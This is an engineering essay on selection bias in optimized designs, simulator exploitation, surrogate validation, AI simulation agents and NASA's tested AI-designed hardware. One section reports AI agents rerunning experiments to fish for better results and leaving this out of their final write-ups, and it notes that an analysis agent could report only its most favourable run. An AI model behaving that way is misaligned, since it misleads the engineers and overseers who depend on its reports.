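In the simplest case, all n brackets have the same true strength S. The model predicts S(1 + ε) for each, where the errors ε are independent and follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ = 0.05. The winner is then just the bracket with the largest error. If F(x) is the probability that one error is below x, the probability that all n are below x is F(x)ⁿ. For large n this is close to zero unless F(x) is very close to 1, so the largest error almost certainly lies far out in the tail. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value,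 standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for its average:

expected largest error ≈ σ × (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

| Brackets scored | Largest error, in standard deviations | Expected overstatement | What a factor of safety of 1.5 really provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 8% | 1.39 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 16% | 1.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 24% | 1.21 |

The bias grows slowly, but the last row depends heavily on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve. A dozen tests can show the typical size of the errors but almost nothing about an error that occurs once in a million designs. If extreme errors are more common than a bell curve implies, the bias is larger.

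Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its usual name and proved that it doesn't depend on bell curves, independent errors or equal strengths. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets out the short proof. Call the predicted strengths V and the true ones μ. Let w be the winner and b the bracket that is truly the strongest. Then

V_w − μ_w ≥ V_w − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

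The first step holds because no bracket is truly stronger than b, and the second because no bracket has a higher prediction than w. If the model is unbiased for each bracket, the last difference averages zero, so the winner's average overstatement cannot be negative.

Real candidates differ in strength, which reduces the bias. With three equally strong designs, the bias is 0.85 standard deviations. It falls to 0.54 if their true strengths are one standard deviation apart and to 0.21 if they are two apart, according to Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their original paper, which had reported 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error. An optimizer tends to undo this reduction, because performance usually changes little near an optimum and the last candidates are almost equally good.

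Correlated errors also reduce the bias, because the part of the error that all the brackets share raises or lowers every prediction equally and so doesn't affect which one is chosen. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the expected overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, the 16 percent overstatement for 1,000 brackets falls to 8 percent. A million slight variations on one bracket therefore behave like a much smaller number of independent candidates. The shared error remains, but the company can estimate it by testing any one of the brackets.

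Human designers also choose the best of several designs. An engineer who compares five independent, equally good sketches should expect the best prediction to be about 6 percent too high, and a carmaker that tunes a car to known crash cases makes a similar selection over many rounds. But people compare fewer designs, and these usually resemble one another and earlier products. Today's factors of safety are based on long experience with structures that people chose from a few candidates, so they probably already cover some selection bias, but nobody set them for the best of a million candidates.

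### Correcting the prediction by shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat a prediction as imperfect evidence and combine it with what engineers knew beforehand. If the true strengths and the errors both follow bell curves, the best estimate of a bracket's true strength is

m + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (prediction − m)

where m is the average strength of the candidates, τ is the standard deviation of their true strengths, and σ is that of the model's errors. The fraction is always below 1, so it shrinks a high prediction toward the average.

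Suppose the candidates average 30 kilonewtons, with τ = 2 and σ = 1.5. The fraction is 4 / (4 + 2.25), or 0.64. The predictions have a standard deviation of √6.25 = 2.5, so the best of 1,000 should score about 30 + 3.24 × 2.5 = 38.1. The corrected estimate is 30 + 0.64 × 8.1, or 35.2 kilonewtons. A bracket that has to carry 36 would therefore pass on the raw prediction but fail on the corrected estimate. The corrected estimate still has a standard deviation of 1.2 kilonewtons, so a cautious engineer would allow for a strength of about 33.

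If the model is equally accurate for every candidate, shrinkage changes the winner's predicted strength but not which design wins. Shrinkage can change the winner when the model is less accurate for unfamiliar shapes. For example, the predicted strength of an unfamiliar bracket shrinks from 38 to 32.5 (σ = 3), while that of a familiar one shrinks only from 36 to 34.8 (σ = 1), so the familiar bracket wins.

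Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply these probabilities. The bracket company can partly do this by estimating σ from validation tests and subtracting σ² from the variance of the predictions to get τ². But a σ measured on old brackets may be far too small for the new ones. The formula also assumes that the errors are scattered at random among the candidates, but an optimizer can steer toward the errors.

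### When the search finds the simulator's mistakes

An optimizer that improves a design step by step can increase favorable errors in the model's prediction, as well as select designs that have them by luck. If a small change to the shape makes the error more favorable, the score rises. The optimizer can't distinguish this from a real improvement, so it makes further changes in the same direction.

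*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects examples from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, which score a population of designs, copy the best ones with random changes, and repeat. In 1997 Robert Feldt applied one to a system that brakes aircraft landing on a carrier. The algorithm almost immediately produced designs with nearly perfect scores. These designs applied forces too large for the computer to store, so the recorded force sometimes came out as zero, which the program scored as a perfectly gentle stop.

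Karl Sims had a similar problem with simulated swimming creatures. His solver calculated motion in small time steps with a method that worked well for ordinary movement, but some creatures twitched small body parts so fast that the numerical errors added up and pushed them through the water at unrealistic speeds. A later simulation of soft robots used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, so the algorithm produced tiny robots that sank into the ground between steps and vibrated forward as the solver pushed them out. Euro NCAP checks the dummy's hip point to detect the same kind of fault.

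Better code would have prevented those errors, but in another case the physical model was incomplete. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a model of the forces between atoms that the physicists had checked thoroughly. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model, but the next search produced an arrangement that violated a different physical law, and they gave up. Requirements can also be incomplete. An optimized lens system met its formal specification but included a lens more than 20 meters thick, because nobody had thought to limit the thickness.

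These stories do not show how often such failures happen, because Lehman and colleagues selected them from 90 submissions. Most of the simulators were research code. People have checked commercial solvers much more, but mainly on the kinds of shapes that people design. The failures were also absurd enough for anyone to notice. A bracket that looks reasonable but gets 15 percent of its predicted strength from a poorly meshed corner would be harder to catch.

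### What newer work on learned models finds

Surrogate models are easy to exploit because they are reliable mainly near their training data, and better designs often lie elsewhere. The theoretical paper *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) identifies this mismatch as the main source of error.

*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) had optimizers and AI agents design wings for flight near the speed of sound. A learned model scored a wing in about a second, while the airflow solver needed about 30 hours of processor-core time. In one run, the learned model predicted lift-to-drag ratios of 32.76 and then 35.70 for two successive wings. The solver gave 32.06 and 33.15, so more than 60 percent of the predicted improvement was error. In another run, the learned model predicted a higher ratio for the second wing than for the first, but the solver gave a lower one.

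Of the 6,629 solver requests in the study, 4,009 returned no score, mostly because the software could not build an acceptable mesh. One optimizer finished its search on the learned model before using the solver. At the lowest lift setting, none of the wings it recommended in ten runs gave a valid solver result, even though the learned model had given them high scores. The wings were not necessarily bad, since a different mesh setting worked for 605 of 1,913 shapes that had failed.

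Optimizers do not always exploit a learned model's errors. *ShapeBench* (2026) describes a task in which optimizers reduced the drag of a wing section averaged over several flight conditions. For the four best methods, the learned model and a conventional airflow program agreed within 0.5 percent. A plausible reason is that an optimizer can exploit a model's error at one condition more easily than errors at several conditions at once.

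A model's average accuracy is a poor guide to which of these outcomes to expect. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) proves that a model can fit the data almost perfectly overall and still select the worst candidate, because a single large error can make that candidate look best. Ma and Zhao also trained two simple models in the same way to choose settings for a machine-learning program. Both models seriously overestimated about a quarter of randomly chosen candidates. When each model picked the best of 1,000 candidates, one never seriously overestimated its pick, while the other always did. The candidates were software settings rather than physical objects, but Ma and Zhao had the true score of every one, which almost nobody has for brackets or wings.

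### Optimized structures and small imperfections

Structural engineers faced a related problem long before learned models existed. Optimization can make a real structure fragile even if the solver predicts the behavior of a perfect one exactly, because real structures always have imperfections.

One cause is the loss of unneeded margin. A conventional bracket has material that carries little load in the analysis but helps if the load comes from an unexpected direction. An optimizer removes it unless the engineers include that load. A second cause is that optimization brings several kinds of failure together. Take a square aluminum tube one meter long, squeezed from both ends, with 80 square millimeters of metal in its cross-section. The optimizer can make it narrow with thick walls or wide with thin ones:

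| Width | Stress at which the whole tube bows | Stress at which the walls buckle |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mm | 72 MPa | 265 MPa |
| 29 mm | 97 MPa | 146 MPa |
| 31 mm | 111 MPa | 112 MPa |
| 37 mm | 158 MPa | 55 MPa |

The tube fails at the lower of the two stresses, so the optimizer chooses a width of 31 millimeters, where they are almost equal. A real tube is slightly bent, which puts extra compression on the wall on the inside of the bend. That wall has plenty of strength left in the 25-millimeter tube, but in the 31-millimeter tube it is already close to buckling. When it buckles, the tube becomes less stiff and bends further, so it can collapse well below 111 megapascals.

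The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter worked out how much such imperfections matter in a doctoral thesis dated 1945, which iMechanica (2007), in *Warner Tjardus Koiter (1914-1997) and his 1945 thesis*, credits with founding the analysis of structures after they buckle. For one common type of buckling, his theory gives

(1 − P/P_c)^(3/2) = 2.6 √|b| × d × P/P_c

where P is the collapse load of the real structure, P_c is that of the perfect one, d is the size of the imperfection divided by the wall thickness, and b measures how sensitive the structure is. With b = −1, a dent one-hundredth as deep as the wall is thick lowers the collapse load by 8 percent, and one a tenth as deep lowers it by about a third. The website Shell Buckling describes thin cylinders squeezed from the ends and thin spheres under outside pressure as extremely sensitive in *imperfection sensitivity from Koiter asymptotic theory*.

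In the early 1970s the British engineer J. M. T. Thompson warned that optimizing a design can itself create instability by making buckling loads coincide. In the lattice bracket discussed earlier, an optimizer would tend to thin the struts until many are about to buckle at once, and printed struts are rarely perfectly straight.

### Remedies and their limits

Robust optimization accounts for imperfections during the search. The computer analyzes each candidate many times with slightly different loads, dimensions and material strengths, and ranks it by, for example, its average strength minus two standard deviations. Engineers can also limit the sensitivity directly. If they require the stress at which the tube's walls buckle to be at least 1.5 times the stress at which the whole tube bows, the optimizer chooses a width of about 29 millimeters. The predicted strength falls by 13 percent, but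 the two kinds of buckling no longer occur at the same stress. *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints* (Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala, 2016) treats material cost and imperfection sensitivity as a trade-off and minimizes them together, though only for a very simple structure.

This is probably the best answer to Thompson's problem, but it covers only the variations that engineers include, and it can require hundreds of simulations per candidate. The robust score is still a prediction, so choosing the design with the best one brings back some selection bias.

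A second approach keeps the search near familiar designs. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) describes an optimizer that rejects any wing too far from its 20 nearest neighbors in the training data. Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*, instead use a learned model that estimates its own confidence. They require high confidence only for the conditions on the glider's planned flight, so they don't reject a good wing because the model is uncertain about other conditions. Without this confidence requirement, the optimizer moved to shapes for which the model was unreliable.

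In the WingBench run with the inflated prediction of 35.70, the AI agent subtracted a penalty that grew with distance from known wings. The next wing reached 33.40 in the solver, slightly better than before, but the one after it was no better. The agent had based the size of the penalty on only two results, which Yang and colleagues call weak evidence.

Such limits can exclude the new designs that make optimization worthwhile. They can also miss a dangerous change, since a strut slightly thinner than the tested ones may be the first to buckle. Training a model to make cautious predictions does not guarantee that it will. Ma and Zhao trained two models with the same cautious method, and one of them still overestimated the design it ranked best by more than the tolerance in 30 percent of trials with 100 candidates.

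The company can also recheck the winner with another solver. If the second solver's errors are independent of the first's, its prediction for the winner has no selection bias, because it played no part in the choice. The company should report this second prediction, not the higher of the two. It also shouldn't recheck the top 20 and choose again by the new scores. If those 20 designs are equally good and the second solver's errors are also 5 percent, the new winner's score will be about 9 percent too high.

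Rerunning the same solver is useful only when the simulation has a random element. For simulated clinical trials, *Improving Adaptive Seamless Designs through Bayesian optimization* (2021) recommends recalculating the best result. A finite element solver normally produces exactly the same error each time. Using a different solver helps with coding and mesh errors, but not with physics that both solvers leave out.

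Rechecking with the solver during the search can improve the design as well as the prediction. *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (2026) describes optimizing an SUV's shape, with the optimizer returning to the airflow solver whenever the learned model's prediction was uncertain. The gap between the model and the solver fell from 2.78 to 1.25 percent, and the drag reduction confirmed by the solver rose from 4.36 to 7.96 percent.

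A physical test of the winning design removes the selection bias, no matter how many candidates the optimizer considered, because the test result did not influence the choice. Ma and Zhao generalize this into a rule that engineers may freely use predictions to propose designs, but may count only true measurements as evidence that a design is good. They prove that under this rule a bad model can lead to wasted tests but cannot invalidate the conclusion.

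They also suggest validating a model on winners instead of random designs. The company would repeat the whole selection on fresh sets of candidates and test only the winner of each. To show with 95 percent confidence that the model seriously overestimates fewer than 1 percent of its winners, the company would have to test about 300 winners without finding a serious overestimate. The same arithmetic gives the 299 coupons in aircraft certification. Testing that many winners is feasible when an accurate solver can replace the physical test, but hardly when someone has to build and break each bracket. The result also no longer applies once the company retrains the model or starts to generate a different kind of candidate.

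Testing only the winning design is much cheaper, but it shows only how one specimen behaves under the loads applied. Selecting among test results can also bring the bias back. If a company breaks five equally strong brackets and reports the best result, a measurement error of 2 percent makes that result about 2.3 percent too high on average. To avoid this, the company should decide before testing which bracket it will test and what result it will accept, and report any failures too.

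## Machine-learned models and AI agents as the analysts

AI can check designs as well as propose them. A surrogate model can replace the solver and predict a bracket's strength in a fraction of a second, but the prediction may be wrong, usually because the shape is unlike those the model learned from. An AI agent can replace the analyst who builds the mesh, applies the loads, runs the solver and writes the report. The agent may run an excellent solver and get an accurate result for the wrong problem, for example because it put the load on the wrong face.

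### How a surrogate learns from a solver

Suppose a company wants to predict bracket strength from eight dimensions. Engineers choose a range for each dimension, spread some hundreds or thousands of sample brackets across those ranges, and run the solver on each one. The surrogate is a formula ŷ(x, θ), often a neural network, where x lists the dimensions and θ is a long list of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts θ to make

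Σ (ŷ(xᵢ, θ) − yᵢ)²

as small as possible, where yᵢ is the strength that the solver computed for bracket i. This is calibration on a large scale, so a close fit proves little. Engineers therefore hold back some of the brackets and compare the surrogate with the solver on those.

A held-out test is fair only for brackets chosen in the same way as the training set. Suppose the solver for the earlier aluminum strut handles both yielding and buckling, and the company trains a surrogate on struts with a slenderness between 10 and 40. Every one of them yields at 350 megapascals, so the surrogate learns to predict 350 every time and passes any held-out test drawn from the same range. At a slenderness of 80 it would probably still predict about 350, although the solver gives 108. A surrogate therefore has its own validation domain, usually smaller than the solver's. Holding out a whole family of designs,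 such as the most slender struts, gives a harder and more informative test.

Engineers can refine a solver's mesh for any new shape and estimate the numerical error, because the equations still apply. Most surrogates don't contain those equations, so engineers can't estimate their error by refinement. Many formulas fit the same data equally well but give different predictions outside it. Engineers can train several surrogates and treat disagreement as a warning, but the surrogates might all predict 350 for the slender strut, and engineers would then get no warning.

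More data helps only slowly when a design has many dimensions. With eight dimensions, trying every combination of a high and a low value for each takes 2⁸, or 256, solver runs, and trying three values for each takes 6,561.

Researchers have also oversold the speed of learned models. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (2024), McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 76 articles claiming that a learned model outperformed a standard numerical method. In 60 of them the comparison was weak, for instance because the standard method was slow or ran at a much higher accuracy than the learned model reached. A good solver on a coarser mesh might have been just as fast. Newer evaluations are more useful to designers because they run the solver on the designs that an optimizer picked. WingBench, the 2026 wing study described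 in the previous section, did this and found a learned model badly wrong in some runs, while ShapeBench found close agreement with the solver on a different task.

### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction turns held-out errors into an interval with a guaranteed hit rate. Engineers take n brackets that played no part in training, compute the surrogate's percentage error on each, and sort the errors by size. To be right with probability 1 − α, they use the error in position

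k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

as the half-width q of the interval. The guarantee is then

P(solver's result lies within ŷ ± q) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 brackets and α = 0.05, k is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 4 percent and the surrogate predicts 30 kilonewtons for a new bracket, the interval runs from 28.8 to 31.2 kilonewtons.

The only assumption in the proof is that the new bracket is exchangeable with the 99, meaning that all orderings of the hundred are equally likely. The new bracket's error is then equally likely to rank anywhere from first to hundredth, so it has a 95 percent chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case it is no larger than q. This holds even if the surrogate is inaccurate, although the intervals will then be wide.

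The interval covers the solver's result, though, not the bracket's real strength. The guarantee also holds only on average across brackets. If nine brackets in ten are stocky, the intervals could be right for 99 percent of the stocky ones and only 60 percent of the slender ones, and still be right 95 percent of the time overall.

An optimizer violates the assumption because it does not pick its bracket at random. In the simplest case of selection bias, with 1,000 equally strong brackets and independent errors that follow a bell curve, the chance that the winner's true strength falls within its 95 percent interval is 0.975¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. Calibrating on the winners of many searches would restore the guarantee, but every winner requires a solver run. Engineers usually find it simpler to use the surrogate to discard weak designs, then run the solver on the one they mean to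 build. This removes the surrogate's error for that design and leaves only the solver's.

### What NASA asks of a learned model

NASA's handbook, approved in February 2026, applies the agency's simulation standard to AI much as it does to other models. AI can be the model, supply its inputs, or automate part of the analyst's work, and in each case the project has to consider how the use of AI affects credibility. A machine-learned surrogate used for a critical decision must be assessed in the same way as a conventional model. It has all the assumptions and limitations of the solver that produced its training data, plus its own. The standard applies less to tools that do not predict how the real object behaves, such as chatbots and note-takers.

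To judge a learned model, NASA wants to know where the training data came from, what choices the developers made in building and training it, and how it performs on validation data independent of the training data. It suggests four kinds of evidence about the data:

- There are enough data to fit every parameter with the confidence the application needs.
- The data cover abnormal conditions as well as normal ones.
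- Someone has looked for coincidental patterns that the model might have picked up.
- Someone has checked that the data are not "too clean", which would leave the model unprepared for noisy real inputs.

According to the handbook, some models may be impossible to assess properly. Even developers who publish a model's parameters often keep its training data private. A company that buys such a surrogate could test it on its own brackets, but could not tell whether those brackets, or very similar ones, had been in the training set.

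### EASA's guidance and its drone study

EASA published an AI roadmap in February 2020 and a first concept paper on machine learning in December 2021. The second issue of the concept paper, from March 2024, extended the guidance from AI that assists people to AI that works alongside them. The guidance mainly covers AI that is part of an aviation system, but EASA also managed an EU-funded study of AI in the simulations used for certification. Garcia refers engineers to the concept paper, the study and EASA's first proposal for AI rules.

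EASA's *MODEL-SI Final dissemination event* (2024) summarizes the study by the Zurich University of Applied Sciences. Under the concept paper, developers must list the sources of uncertainty and sort them into natural variation and lack of knowledge. They should reduce natural variation as far as practical and allow for the rest without compromising safety. They address lack of knowledge through "learning assurance", which means showing that they had enough suitable data and used it effectively.

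The team modeled an electric drone that takes off on four rotors and flies forward with a fifth. A neural network predicted each rotor's thrust and torque from the airspeed, two flow angles and five rotor speeds. The team trained it first on about 2,000 results from a simple rotor theory, then on about 60 from a more detailed code that tracks the swirling wake. The combined network had an average error of 3.06 percent on held-out data, compared with 10.8 percent for a network trained on the detailed results alone. An older statistical method, co-kriging, had an error of 3.9 percent and took 4 minutes to train instead of 55.

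The 3 percent error measures how well the network reproduced simulated data, so it does not show how far the network's predictions were from the real thrust. When the team compared solvers on the complete drone, the wake code's thrust for the front rotor was 9 to 18 percent lower than the thrust from three even more detailed airflow simulations, which differed from one another by up to 11 percent. The team had planned to use such simulations as its reference, but they took too much computation to run often enough.

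The network also estimated its own uncertainty, but the estimate stayed about the same in cases where the errors were larger. The team listed this as a possible limitation, and it is a serious one because engineers most need a warning in those cases. The team also found that error scores on test data were not always reliable and that a person had to check the results. *Lesson Learned* (Apicella, Coretti and colleagues, 2024) describes uneven coverage of the flight conditions and overfitting, and recommends checking the network against some operational tests. The network's answers varied slightly from run to run, which disrupted the standard calculation of steady flight. The network was also slower than the simple theory, so the simulator could no longer always run in real time.

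NASA's first kind of evidence would be hard to supply for this network, which had 174,932 parameters, more than eight for every thrust or torque value in its training data. Taken literally, the criterion would rule out many networks that work well, since a network can predict accurately even with more parameters than data. Performance on independent data is probably the better test, but there were only about 60 detailed results, so few were available for it.

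The project's slides consider whether AI could drive the whole certification process and answer, "Probably not or not yet."

### Agents that run the simulation

An agent that uses a conventional solver avoids most of these problems, because the solver's equations apply to any shape. The best agents now rarely fail on well-posed textbook problems. *OSWorld-Science* (2026) includes 14 tasks in the airflow program OpenFOAM, such as flow through a pipe and around a cylinder. Each task supplies a coarse and a fine mesh, and the agent must produce the converged solution on both. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 passed all 14, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 13.

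Simulation agents score lower when they get less help. In *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, Shi and Zhang (2026) tested general-purpose coding agents running on models that have since been surpassed. On FoamBench, a set of 110 OpenFOAM cases, the best agent's velocity and pressure fields matched the reference in 96.4 percent of cases. But the cases are adapted from OpenFOAM's official tutorials, and the agent had to read the relevant tutorial first. Without tutorials, it scored 80.9 percent. On FEABench, whose 15 problems require a value within 10 percent of the known answer, the best agents solved five. A new bracket has no tutorial, so the lower scores are a better guide to how well an agent would analyze one.

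An AI agent completing a simulation run is weak evidence that the result is correct. In *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 30 tasks on wind around buildings. On 28 tasks, the agent scored at least the number of points available for producing the right files, records and raw data. On only 6 did it earn credit for reported values that an independent program could recompute from the raw output. *Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations* (2026) reports 3,072 attempts by OpenAI's Codex agent to solve physics equations. Of these, 871 failed because the answer was inaccurate and only 4 because the program crashed. The agent passed 93 percent of the simpler tasks but only 44 percent of those in which several equations depended on one another.

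### Errors that leave no trace in the solver

A simulator catches only some of an agent's mistakes. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) distinguishes inputs that the simulator rejects from inputs that are valid individually but wrong together, such as a permissible material assigned to the wrong region. The agent can fix a rejected input because the simulator reports the error, but a simulation with a wrong combination may run to completion without reporting one. Shi and Zhang found that agents also rely too heavily on tutorials, copying every setting and missing a boundary condition that the new task implies.

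The solver checks described earlier do little to catch such mistakes. If an agent hangs the oxygen tank from the wrong hole in the bracket in its model, the calculated stress will still converge as the mesh gets finer. The grid convergence index may be 1 percent, and the report would then give a precise stress for a load that the real bracket never carries.

*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026) shows five finite element inputs of this kind. Each ran to completion and produced a plausible result but departed from the specification in one place. The paper's remedy is a program that reconstructs the equations encoded in the input file so that they can be compared with those the engineer asked for. The program uses neither a solver nor a language model. This kind of check seems promising because it examines what the agent actually set up, regardless of how plausible the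 stress plot looks.

Agents are also inconsistent. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, tested models on 17 finite element coding tasks, such as modelling bending plates and yielding metal, and ran each task five times. An agent built on Claude Opus 5 had an estimated 96.5 percent chance of getting at least one of three attempts right, but only a 77.1 percent chance of getting all three right. The higher figure is useful only if someone can identify the correct attempt, and even AI can find that difficult. The model that wrote the best code without running it was much worse at writing tests. Only 49.9 percent of its tests accepted correct code and rejected faulty code, compared with 82.6 percent for the model that wrote the best tests.

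### Reports that overstate the result

An engineer who relies on an AI agent's report has to trust the agent's account of what it did. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better way to train an AI model. The better of the two achieved 15 percent of the gain from a recent human method. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance, and their transcripts show that both recognized this. Fable 5 wrote that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

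That was machine-learning research, but an agent that analyzes a bracket has similar opportunities. It could try ten defensible combinations of mesh and joint stiffness and report only the one with the largest margin. Selecting the result this way would tend to overstate the margin. Nobody could detect this from the report alone, but an engineer could detect it from a complete log of runs that the agent cannot edit.

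### When the checker shares the designer's errors

Many companies will want to have a second agent check the first. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 attempts in which an agent submitted wrong code. In 73.1 percent of them, the agent's tests left out important cases, and in 70.3 percent it relied on generic checks of consistency. A check that the forces balance, for example, would pass a bracket loaded at the wrong hole. In 28.5 percent of the attempts, the tests contained the same error as the code, so the wrong code passed.

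Suppose a designer agent makes a dangerous mistake in 10 percent of its designs, and a checker overlooks 10 percent of mistakes. If the two are independent, 1 percent of designs end up with an undetected mistake. Now suppose that 30 percent of the designer's mistakes come from a false belief that the checker shares and therefore never questions. The rate becomes

0.10 × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 3.7 percent

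A second checker that shares the belief reduces this only to 3.1 percent, and more copies can never bring it below 3 percent. Twenty approvals from the same model would be only slightly stronger evidence than one, even though they would look overwhelming.

Having a different company's model check the design may help less than it seems to, because both models have probably learned from many of the same textbooks and tutorials. Surrogates have the same problem when the optimizer and the checker use different networks trained on the same solver runs, because both networks lack data on the same shapes. Shared inputs can be worse than a shared model. If the designer's load file omits the sideways pull on the oxygen bracket, a checker that starts from that file will omit it too, whatever solver it uses.

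A company can make the checker more independent by giving it the original requirements instead of the designer's files, and by hiding the designer's answer until the checker has produced its own. In an exploratory trial by Hamdi and colleagues, one agent wrote the code and a separate agent wrote the tests. The chance of getting all three attempts right rose to 88.8 percent, the highest of any arrangement they tried. A check that uses a different method, such as a hand calculation or a physical test, is even more independent.

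### What AI checking adds

Even an imperfect AI checker can examine parts of a design that nobody would otherwise check. Engineers never checked by hand the walls of Sleipner A that later failed, and the reviewer of the Miami footbridge skipped its joints and construction stages. An agent could make a separate simple calculation for every wall, joint and stage, and repeat it whenever the design changed.

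Checks made during the work can also save effort. Qu and colleagues added a framework that compared the agent's settings with the task's requirements and its reported values with the raw data. The agent then earned numerical credit on 17 of 30 tasks, up from 6, and its average number of steps fell from 130 to 105. Ordinary programs with fixed rules, which do not share a language model's errors, did much of this checking.

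Suppose a structure has 2,000 joints, of which two are dangerously weak. A checker that catches 80 percent of weak joints and wrongly flags 1 percent of sound ones will flag about 22. An engineer can examine 22 joints closely, but could hardly do the same for all 2,000. Because the checker will miss one weak joint in five, the company should use it in addition to the review it would have done anyway, especially for joints whose failure would bring down the structure.

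## How AI-designed objects have been tested so far

An object designed by an algorithm first went into space in 2006. In the best-documented cases since then, engineers have tested the physical object before relying on it, and the results show which predictions were accurate.

### The ST5 antenna

On March 22, 2006, NASA launched three satellites, each about half a meter across, on its Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission. They carried a small antenna that an evolutionary algorithm had designed, a wire bent at odd angles. Its developers, Linden, Hornby and colleagues, call it the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

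Each candidate antenna was described by a set of building instructions, such as adding a wire of a certain length or turning by a certain angle. A simulator calculated how it would send and receive radio waves. The algorithm then multiplied a penalty for reflected power by penalties for weak signals, and searched for the design with the smallest product.

Engineers measure reflected power by the voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR):

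fraction of power reflected = ((VSWR − 1) / (VSWR + 1))²

NASA required a standing wave ratio below 1.2 when transmitting, so the antenna could reflect at most 0.8 percent of the power back into the transmitter. The signal between 40 and 80 degrees from the antenna's axis also had to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna radiating equally in all directions.

The first design had four identical arms and met these requirements. During its flight-qualification tests, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit, where the antenna also needed to send some signal close to its axis. A symmetrical four-armed antenna sends none straight along the axis, so the team switched to a single arm. They also ruled out branching shapes, which had been hard to build precisely enough. Within a month they had a new design and a prototype.

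Tests at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, in a chamber that absorbs stray radio waves, confirmed that the new antenna met the requirements. The design was then approved for the mission, and engineers installed flight-qualified copies on the satellites, according to Tech Briefs. On a mock-up of the satellite, a pair of evolved antennas reached 93 percent efficiency, compared with 38 percent for a contractor's conventionally designed pair.

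Antennas are well suited to simulation because the equations for radio waves around a wire are established. They are also easy to test, since engineers can measure an antenna's signal in every direction without damaging it, whereas they have to break a bracket to find out how strong it is.

### NASA's evolved structures

Ryan McClelland, an engineer at Goddard, developed a process called Evolved Structures for designing brackets and mounts. The engineer enters the loads, the material, the manufacturing method, the surfaces to keep and the spaces to avoid. Commercial software then generates shapes by topology optimization.

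McClelland (2022), in *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing*, describes a bracket for EXCITE, a balloon-borne telescope that studies planets around other stars. The bracket had to hold a 1.35-kilogram mirror assembly through the shock of a parachute opening. It also had to weigh about 0.2 kilograms and have no natural vibration below 100 hertz, so that the telescope's cooler would not shake it. Two experienced engineers spent two days on the problem, while the software needed half an hour of an engineer's time and about an hour of computing. Slides by McClelland (2023), also titled *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing*, give the predicted results:

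| Design | Mass | Lowest frequency | Highest stress | Could a shop make it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers, version 1 | 0.59 kg | 137 Hz | 26 MPa | Yes |
| Engineers, version 2 | 0.18 kg | 37 Hz | 189 MPa | Only with changes |
| Engineers, version 3 | 0.27 kg | 65 Hz | 103 MPa | Only with changes |
| Engineers, version 4 | 0.18 kg | 108 Hz | 61 MPa | No |
| Software, milled | 0.20 kg | 147 Hz | 15 MPa | Yes |
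| Software, 3D-printed | 0.20 kg | 177 Hz | 11 MPa | Yes |

NASA then built several versions of the software's designs. Three went through vibration tests, and their lowest frequencies were within 3 percent of the predictions. The strength predictions were much less accurate. The brackets generally failed at more than three times the predicted load, and the milled bracket was stronger than the printed ones, the opposite of what the model had predicted.

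McClelland thinks the predicted loads were too low because the analysis used the stress at the single worst point in the mesh. The strength values for the printed metals, taken from manufacturers' data sheets, may have caused the wrong ranking. McClelland regards the extra strength as the key result. It is reassuring for these brackets, but a model that is wrong by a factor of three is a poor guide to how much material a part needs, and it might overestimate the strength of another shape. An engineer who relied on the model to pick the strongest bracket would also have chosen the wrong one.

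For this reason, NASA does not rely on the optimizer's own analysis. In *Evolved Structures Guide for GSFC Applications*, McClelland warns that the optimizer's coarse mesh misses local stress peaks, and requires a detailed finite element analysis before anyone makes the part. For flight parts, specialists do further analysis, and the strength of printed metal has to be measured in tests. Inspectors check at least the position and size of every structural member, mainly to catch gross errors such as a part made from the wrong file.

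One of the guide's rules could still lead engineers to misjudge the stress near bolts. Where a bolt holds the part, the model treats the connection as perfectly rigid, which produces unrealistically high stresses. The guide generally allows engineers to use the highest stress one element away instead. In its example, this reduces the stress from 232.5 to 83 megapascals. Ignoring the artificial peak is reasonable, but the replacement value depends on element size, and these parts are usually most stressed near the bolts.

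McClelland argues that the process adds no risk to a project, partly because engineers can use the same analysis, inspection and tests as for any other part. That seems right as long as they do so. In the 2023 slides, inspection and qualification still come between manufacture and flight. According to the slides, the software produces bad designs if engineers give it the wrong requirements, but human designs are no more robust against unplanned loads. In 2024, NASA planned to use such parts on missions including Dragonfly, a probe to Saturn's moon Titan (McClelland, 2024, *Evolved Structures*).

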